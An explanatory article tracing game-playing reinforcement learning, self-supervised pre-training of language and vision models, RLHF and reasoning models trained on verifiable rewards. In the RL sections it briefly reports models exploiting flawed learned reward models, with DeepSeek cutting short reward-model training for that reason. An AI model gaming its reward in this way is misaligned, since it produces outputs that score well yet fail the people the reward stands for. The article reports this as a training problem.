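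Search remained essential during play. The final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Its network alone, choosing the most probable move without search, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches between AlphaZero and leading programs.

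| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that used human data |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
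| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

The training times were short because AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. Its nine hours of chess training correspond to about five years on one chip. During play, it searched far more selectively than its opponent Stockfish, examining 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

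AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move. MuZero, from 2019, learns a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the network into three functions:

s₀ = h(observations)
rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)
pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The function h turns the board or screen into a hidden state, s₀. The function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state, much as an RNN updates its memory. The function f produces move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. The search can therefore explore sequences of moves using the network's predictions. Training only requires the hidden states to yield accurate predictions of rewards, search probabilities and results, so they need not resemble a board.

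MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system. Looking ahead helped less in Atari than in Go, and the gains in Atari levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate for Atari.

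### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In Go, both players see the whole board, but Dota 2 and StarCraft II hide parts of the map, run in real time and involve thousands of decisions per game. The systems that mastered them relied on LSTMs to keep track of earlier events.

OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in Dota 2. It trained by playing against its current version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. According to OpenAI (2019), it played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) gives the training compute as about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, over 100,000 times AlexNet's.

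OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, if the 3,140 games its opponents abandoned are counted as wins. Without those, it won 99.0%. But the game was a restricted version with 17 of the 117 playable characters, and hand-written rules decided which items to buy. The reward also included extra signals, such as collecting resources, that OpenAI's staff chose from their knowledge of the game.

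DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II by imitating human games and then training in a league of agents that played one another. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an early version in which each agent gained up to 200 years of experience in 14 days. This version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by 5–0. Its agents could see all visible units without moving the game's camera. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to move the camera and had trained for only seven days.

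Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a later version of AlphaStar, restricted to a camera view and limited in how fast it could act, ranked above 99.8% of rated human players after 44 days of training. Human games were important to this result. In a smaller experiment, AlphaStar's rating was 1,540 with all its uses of human data and 149 with none, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Human data helps because an agent that knows how to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, and random exploration almost never produces the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well.

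### Why self-play works, and what it needs

Self-play matches the learner with an opponent of similar ability. A beginner who plays only champions loses almost every game, so the results barely distinguish good moves from bad ones. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game the learner loses 99% of the time carries 0.08 bits on average. The opponent improves along with the learner, and no human has to supply stronger examples. The rules also determine each result exactly, so the learner cannot win by exploiting a judge's mistakes.

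Playing an equal opponent doesn't guarantee progress, however. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a learner can cycle among them forever. In the StarCraft experiments, self-play alone produced a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with games that favoured difficult past opponents. But its win rate against the past opponent it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. AlphaStar's league therefore included agents whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main agents.

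Self-play also needs a simulator that is fast, cheap to run and safe to fail in. A thousand physical robots working day and night would take 45 years to gather as much experience as OpenAI Five. MuZero planned without being given the rules, but it still needed a simulator, and its Atari training used 20 billion frames, more than ten years of play at normal speed. Many tasks also have no exact way to determine a winner. There are no fixed rules for judging which of two essays is better, and a business decision may take years to show its effect.

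The learning method transferred between games much better than the trained systems did. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and a chess network with outputs for 4,672 possible moves has no output for placing a Go stone. Even small changes within a game could require much more training. When OpenAI expanded its Dota 2 system's pool of characters to 25, several weeks of extra training brought its play with the new characters only to about the 95th percentile of players, below professional level. None of these systems had learned language or general facts about the world that could be reused for another task.

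By 2026, the methods of the AlphaGo line were in use well beyond games. Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, cites AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search to prove mathematical statements. A program can check a formal proof, just as it can check the result of a game. Hassabis also writes that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't specify which. Developers now use RL to train language models on human preferences and checkable answers, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Richard Sutton have argued that AI should learn mainly from experience. In robotics, training in simulation can avoid slow physical practice. OpenAI used the training software behind OpenAI Five to train a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn a block, and the skill worked on the real hand.

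### What experts expected for Go

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, guessed "maybe ten years" but added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. When news of its earlier win over Fan Hui came out, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that many had expected such a win to take at least another decade. David Fotland, another Go programmer, called the jump in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

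Extrapolating from past progress gave more accurate dates. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in about four years, which was one year too early. In 2012, the program Zen beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap (four extra stones on the board at the start). Programs had been improving by about one stone a year, so a rougher calculation gives an even match around 2016.

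This agreement is weaker evidence for trend forecasting than it looks. Progress had slowed in the years before AlphaGo, so a forecast made in 2014 from recent data would have given a later date. AlphaGo also had far more staff and hardware than the small projects that produced the trend, and the trend gave no reason to expect Google's investment.

There is little evidence that experts were badly wrong about when computers would master Go, because nobody had surveyed them systematically. In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, estimated that it would take about ten years, which was nearly right, but he expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant part, and AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. In 2015, Michael Bowling, who had worked on computer poker, predicted that computers would reach superhuman Go within five years.

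## Self-supervised learning and pre-trained models

DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game. From 2018 onward, developers working on language instead trained one network on a large body of text and then used it for many tasks. The training targets came from the text itself, so nobody had to label it. This approach combines self-supervised learning and pre-training, two ideas that people often treat as one.

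Self-supervised learning and pre-training can each occur without the other. Self-supervised learning trains a model on targets taken from the data itself. In pre-training, developers train a model and then reuse its weights as the starting point for other tasks.

Image recognition used pre-training without self-supervision. Howard and Ruder (2018) note in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that developers rarely trained practical image systems from scratch. They took a network that had learned to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet and adapted it to other tasks, such as locating objects in a scene. Self-supervision can also occur without pre-training, as when a network learns to predict the next word of emails only to suggest words while people type, and nobody reuses its weights for anything else.

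| | Weights reused for other tasks | Weights used for one task |
|---|---|---|
| People supply the targets | ImageNet classifier adapted to locate objects | Network trained only to sort photographs |
| The data supply the targets | BERT, GPT-3 | Network trained only to complete emails |

Self-supervised learning suits pre-training because pre-training needs a lot of data and unlabelled text is plentiful. An earlier method, CoVe, reused part of a translation network, so its training text was limited to sentences that people had translated. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) reports that ELMo, which learned from unlabelled text, improved a question-answering system by 4.7 points, while CoVe had improved one by 1.8. The comparison is rough because the two starting systems differed.

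### Word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained word vectors with two prediction tasks. In one, a network averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, then predicts the missing word. In the other, called skip-gram, it takes one word and predicts its neighbours. For example, given "cat" from "the cat drank the milk", it is trained to predict words such as "drank". Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. The networks have no nonlinear hidden layer, which reduced computation enough for them to learn from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

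Differences between word vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". In a made-up example with two numbers per vector, if "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 3) and "king" is (5, 1), the result is (5, 3). The program then looks for the word with the nearest vector, excluding "man", "woman" and "king", which makes the test somewhat easier.

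On nearly 20,000 questions of this kind, skip-gram vectors gave the exact expected word for 55% of questions about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, and 59% of questions about grammar. Vectors from a recurrent language model trained on the same text scored 9% and 36%. Extra text helped much more when the vectors were long. Increasing the training text from 24 million to 783 million words raised accuracy from 13.4% to 23.2% with 50 numbers per word, and from 24.0% to 50.4% with 600.

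In this scheme, a word has the same vector in every sentence. Chawla and colleagues give the example of "python", whose vector may represent the reptile even in a sentence about programming. Later language models solve this by calculating a new vector for each word from the text around it.

### Next words and masked words

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The usual loss, cross-entropy, looks like this for one word:

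loss = −Σ y(w) ln p(w) = −ln p(actual next word)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Here p(w) is the probability the model gives to word w, and y(w) is 1 for the word that comes next and 0 for all others, so only the term for that word is nonzero. Suppose that after "The doctor examined the" a model gives "patient" a probability of 0.5 and "wound" 0.2. The loss is 0.69 if the text continues with "patient" and 1.61 if it continues with "wound".

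The slope of the loss with respect to each word's score before softmax is p(w) − y(w). When the actual word is "wound", the slope is −0.8 for "wound" and +0.5 for "patient", so gradient descent raises the first score and lowers the second. Training repeats this for every word in the text and reduces the average loss.

Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 (a loss of 3.02), compared with 35.8 (a loss of 3.58) for the best earlier model that had not trained on that collection.

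Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a network can learn many tasks by predicting words, because ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of those tasks. One page in their collection quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that can translate will predict "parfum" better than one that can't, so training a model to predict such passages encourages it to learn translation.

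A model that reads from left to right cannot use the words after a gap to predict what fills it. In "She sat on the bank and watched the boats", the word "boats" shows which kind of bank the writer means, but such a model processes "bank" before it reaches "boats". Google's BERT avoids this problem by hiding words and predicting them from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. They replaced 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. They did not mask every selected token because the marker never appears in real use, and a network trained only on masked targets would be poorly prepared for ordinary text.

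In a like-for-like test, Devlin and colleagues trained the smaller BERT model once to predict masked words and once to predict the next word from left to right. The masked version scored 87.9 at finding answers in Wikipedia passages, and the left-to-right version scored 77.8. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the gap was much smaller, at 83.9% against 82.1%. However, masking provides about 150 training targets per thousand tokens instead of a thousand, and a network trained to fill gaps is not naturally suited to writing text from beginning to end.

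### Images and video

Pictures have no next word, so researchers needed other targets. In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns every copy into a vector and has to recognise which two belong together. The loss has the same form as for words:

loss = −ln [ exp(s₊) / Σ exp(sₖ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity score between two copies of the same picture, and the sum runs over all the candidates. If the matching copy scores 4 and two other pictures score 1 and 0, the matching copy's probability is 94% and the loss is 0.07. The network can lower this loss only by keeping what the copies share, such as the shape of a dog, and ignoring the crop and the colours.

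Google's SimCLR, from 2020, showed that self-supervised learning could greatly reduce the need for labels. After contrastive training, it learned to classify ImageNet pictures with 1% of the labels and reached a top-5 accuracy of 85.8%, slightly better than the winning result of AlexNet, which was trained with all the labels.

Masked-image training is closer to BERT. The masked autoencoder, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2021, cuts a picture into small squares, hides 75% of them and reconstructs the missing pixels. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 × 16, so the network receives 49 and fills in 147. The hidden share is far larger than BERT's 15% because neighbouring parts of a picture are so alike. Chawla and colleagues similarly note that a picture of a cat is still recognisable after losing many of its pixels. After further training on labelled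 pictures, the largest masked autoencoder classified 87.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly on its first guess.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learns from images on the web and the text that accompanies them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each text. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, a batch of N pairs gives N × N possible combinations, and training makes the two vectors more similar in the N real pairs and less similar in the other combinations.

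To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a leopard", and CLIP picks the one that best matches the picture, without any training on the categories. CLIP got 76.2% of ImageNet pictures right on its first guess, about as many as a well-known 2015 network trained on ImageNet's labels. It was also much more robust than ImageNet-trained networks of equal accuracy. CLIP is a borderline case of self-supervision because people wrote the captions, but they wrote them for their own readers, and the text came with the pictures.

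By 2025, training on images without text had also reached a very large scale. Meta's DINOv3, released that August, has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.7 billion images. During training, one copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy that is given a different crop of the same image. Developers can keep the trained weights fixed and add small networks on top for tasks such as outlining objects or estimating depth.

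Video adds motion, but its exact pixels are hard to predict because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, instead predicts the network's own vectors for the hidden parts of a video. It trained first on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then guide robot arms to pick up and place objects in laboratories that did not appear in those recordings. This addresses the shortage of physical practice that limited reinforcement learning in robotics, although picking up objects is a simple task.

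### From fixed features to fine-tuning

ELMo and ULMFiT, both from early 2018, used LSTMs, and they reused them in different ways.

ELMo combines one language model that reads forwards with another that reads backwards. Peters and colleagues trained it on about 30 million sentences, then usually froze its weights and passed its vectors to a separate network built for each task. For each word, the task network receives a weighted sum of ELMo's layers:

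ELMo = γ Σⱼ sⱼ hⱼ

The vector hⱼ comes from layer j, and each task learns its own weights sⱼ and overall scale γ. Separate weights are useful because the lower layers capture more grammar and the higher layers capture more of a word's meaning in context. Models using ELMo set new records on all six tasks in the study. The gains ranged from 0.7 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another to 4.7 points on SQuAD, a question-answering test based on Wikipedia passages.

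ULMFiT instead continues to train the language model itself, a method called fine-tuning. Howard and Ruder trained a three-layer LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, then on texts from the target task, and finally on labelled examples with a small classifier on top. The last stage can erase what the network learned in the first. To prevent this, they began by changing only the last layer, then allowed the earlier ones to change one at a time. They also divided the step size by 2.6 for each layer down. On film reviews, ULMFiT had an error rate of 4.6%, compared with 5.9% for the best earlier system. With 100 labelled reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels.

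OpenAI's first GPT model, also from 2018, applied fine-tuning to a transformer with 12 layers. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it to predict the next word in over 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books for their long continuous passages, which the shuffled sentences used to train ELMo lacked. After fine-tuning, GPT set records on 9 of 12 datasets. On RTE, a test with only 2,490 training examples, it got 56.0% right, while an earlier system got 61.7%.

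BERT followed GPT within months. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, about the same size as GPT, and its larger version has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Both were trained on 3.3 billion words, 2.5 billion from Wikipedia and the rest from books. The training tasks were to fill in masked words and to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

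Fine-tuning BERT adds very few new weights. To sort sentence pairs into three categories, the larger version needs a table of 3 × 1,024 new weights. To find an answer in a passage, it needs two new vectors, one to pick out the answer's first word and one to pick out its last. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights, old and new, on the labelled examples. Starting from the pre-trained network, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

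The larger BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, while GPT scored 72.8. Better pre-training helped even on tasks with few labels, such as RTE, where BERT raised the result to 70.1%. On the first version of SQuAD, a combination of seven BERT networks scored 93.2, above the human score of 91.2. On the second version, which includes questions the passage does not answer, BERT scored 83.1 and people scored 89.5, so the first result does not show that BERT understood the passages better than people.

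Pre-training removed most of the work of designing a network for each task, but each task still needed its own labelled examples and its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

GPT-2 was an attempt to do without a separate fine-tuned copy of the model for each task. Radford and colleagues described the systems of the time as "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists". They trained a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters on 8 million web pages, chosen because they had been linked on Reddit and the links had received at least three points. They then tested the model on various tasks without training it on them.

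OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets at its original task of predicting text. It also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score over 92%. GPT-2 was mostly weak at other tasks. It answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, though on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four simple baseline systems trained on over 127,000 examples.

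GPT-3 kept nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was over 100 times larger. It had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and could process 2,048 tokens at a time. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). About 60% came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, 22% from pages linked on Reddit, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. They sampled the better sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

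With GPT-3, a user could specify a task in the prompt, an approach called in-context learning. For example, the most likely continuation of "dog → chien, house → maison, bread →" is "pain", the French word for bread. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3.

Fine-tuning updates a network's weights by gradient descent on thousands of examples or more, and the changes persist. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the examples in a prompt don't affect the next prompt unless the user includes them again. Fine-tuning usually gave higher scores in 2020, but a network fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can also learn patterns specific to that dataset and fail on slightly different material.

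| Test | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best earlier or fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual knowledge) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

Examples can make a task's format clear. In LAMBADA, for instance, the passage must end after exactly one more word. Without examples, nothing in the input indicates this, so the model gives some probability to longer continuations.

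On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. It was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, and did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its advantage was that a single set of weights was used for over two dozen datasets as well as arithmetic and word puzzles, whereas BERT needed a separately fine-tuned copy for each test. People could also give GPT-3 tasks that no researcher had prepared a dataset for.

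It is harder to tell whether the model learns from the examples or merely recognises a familiar task. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on artificial puzzles that were unlikely to be common on the web. When they inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time from an instruction alone and 67% of the time with examples. For words with their letters rotated, as in "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", the rate rose from 4% to 38%. These large gains suggest that the examples supplied something new. GPT-3 could hardly ever read a word spelled backwards, but its input consists of tokens, so it has no direct access to the letters.

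### Do these models only recombine their text?

In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training text according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They called such a system a "stochastic parrot". The objection can mean that models reuse memorised passages, or that they apply familiar patterns in new combinations but cannot go beyond them.

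Memorisation can make test results unreliable. The text of four Wikipedia-related tests was entirely in GPT-3's training data, so Brown and colleagues left those tests out. They had tried to remove other test material from the training data, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They concluded from a later analysis that this had little effect on most scores, and they marked or withheld the doubtful ones.

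Arithmetic is a clearer test of whether GPT-3 memorised its answers, because there are so many possible problems. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. A search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 test additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. The search covered just two ways of writing each problem, so it may have missed some, but not nearly enough to explain these scores. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which a table of memorised answers would not produce.

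Still, it had not reliably learned the general method. Its accuracy dropped to about 25% with four digits and below 10% with five, although the procedure is the same. Proponents of either version of the "parrot" objection have to explain the first result, and opponents have to explain this drop in accuracy.

Similar evidence came from reasoning models in 2025. Researchers at Apple gave them puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt contained the solution method. Critics replied that the test partly measured how long an answer the models could write. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so 15 disks require 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution. The drop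 in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of an inability to reason, though it fits the older finding that models can fail to carry out a known procedure over many steps.

Newly written problems are better evidence because their answers cannot be in the training text. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians who searched the literature found no earlier solution, but they found similar results that used similar methods. AI systems solved much better-known open problems later that year.

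These results show that models can do more than repeat or splice passages. The models may still be recombining known methods, but much of human mathematics could be described the same way, and recombination in that sense sets no clear limit on what a model can find. The systems behind the 2025 and 2026 results were also trained further with reinforcement learning, so their success can't be attributed to word prediction alone.

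## Reinforcement learning on pre-trained models

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, but not necessarily to answer questions well or solve problems. From 2022 onward, developers increasingly trained models to do these things with reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo. Rewarding responses that people preferred produced assistants that follow instructions, and rewarding answers that passed automatic checks produced the reasoning models that now solve research problems in mathematics.

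### Why RL needs a pre-trained model

RL can only reinforce what a system already does at least occasionally. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and only one ten-token answer earns a reward. If the model picks tokens at random, it will write that answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward to learn from. DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

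A pre-trained model's attempts are sensible enough that some of them succeed. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems at the start of its RL training. At that rate, 16 attempts yield 2.5 correct answers on average. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes this initial accuracy to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pre-training text.

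In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results of RL depend on the model it starts from. They used chess because complete training runs take little compute. Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict moves in human games, then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally trained with RL on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 for solving a whole puzzle and 0 if the model made any wrong move.

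A model's loss on human games before RL was a good predictor of its puzzle score after a given amount of RL, and models with more pre-training improved faster during RL. The best share of compute for RL depended on the total budget, rising from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model trained on mathematical text also gained more from RL after longer pre-training.

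### RL from human feedback

Most requests to an assistant, such as to write a short story, have no answer that a program can check. RL from human feedback instead bases the reward on people's judgements. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good responses that a team of about 40 contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

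These pairs trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

σ converts the difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response. If the better response scores 2 and the worse one 1, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round, it is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so gradient descent pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

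In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to new prompts and the reward model scored them. An RL algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then made high-scoring responses more likely, in small steps. The quantity it maximised includes a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

reward = r − β ln( π / π₀ )

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the fine-tuned model, respectively, assign to the response. Suppose a response scores 2 and is 100 times as likely under the current model as under the fine-tuned one. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46, which leaves a reward of 1.54.

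The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates human judgement. In a test, it correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences of contractors whose rankings were not in its training data, while the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A language model that drifts too far from its starting point can find responses that score well but people would dislike.

People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

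These figures measure how well the models followed requests, and the small model had not overtaken GPT-3 in knowledge. RL lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests, including SQuAD and translation from French, until Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pre-training text into the last stage of training.

### RL from verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning does not need a reward model when a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with automatic tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games as suitable areas. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, notes that such a check takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer the same score, whereas a learned reward model has flaws that the language model can learn to exploit.

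DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question, checks them and compares each with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Gradient descent then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.58, so rare successes have more influence than common ones. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the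 question.

PPO needs an additional network, usually about as large as the language model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason using only RL on DeepSeek-V3-Base, without examples of human reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for using a set format to separate its reasoning from its answer. The model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when its most common answer across several attempts was scored.

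The answers also grew longer during training, to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although the reward did not favor length. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives, and at one point suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. RL made these behaviors common but may not have created them, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its pre-training text contained many worked solutions, including a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

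R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages, again starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

| Test (score in %) | R1-Zero | R1 after fine-tuning on readable reasoning | R1 after RL on reasoning | R1 after fine-tuning on mixed tasks | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
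| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference on general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek's RL on problems with checkable answers raised its model's AIME score by 15 points but barely changed the model's ability to follow instructions. The largest gain on general requests came in the final stage, which added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the reward models for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

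### Compute spent at answering time

A reasoning model can use more compute on a hard question, either by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and choosing one. OpenAI introduced this approach to the public with o1 in September 2024. Two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) show o1's accuracy on AIME rising, one with the compute used for RL training and the other with the compute used for answering. Both charts use a logarithmic compute axis, so each further gain required more compute than the last.

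| Model and method | Answers sampled per problem | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 9% or 12% (OpenAI gives both figures) |
| o1 | 1 | 74% |
| o1, most common answer | 64 | 83% |
| o1, answer with the best score from a trained scoring function | 1,000 | 93% |

Voting helps when correct answers agree and mistakes differ. If a model finds the right answer in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, then 64 attempts contain about 26 copies of the right answer and no more than about 6 of any wrong one. The vote is almost always right, even though most individual attempts are wrong. But if one wrong answer appears in half of the attempts, extra samples make the vote more likely to choose it.

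OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The results showed that the model could write many of the correct programs but could not reliably identify them. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 213 points by selecting promising programs, and would have averaged 156 by submitting at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold.

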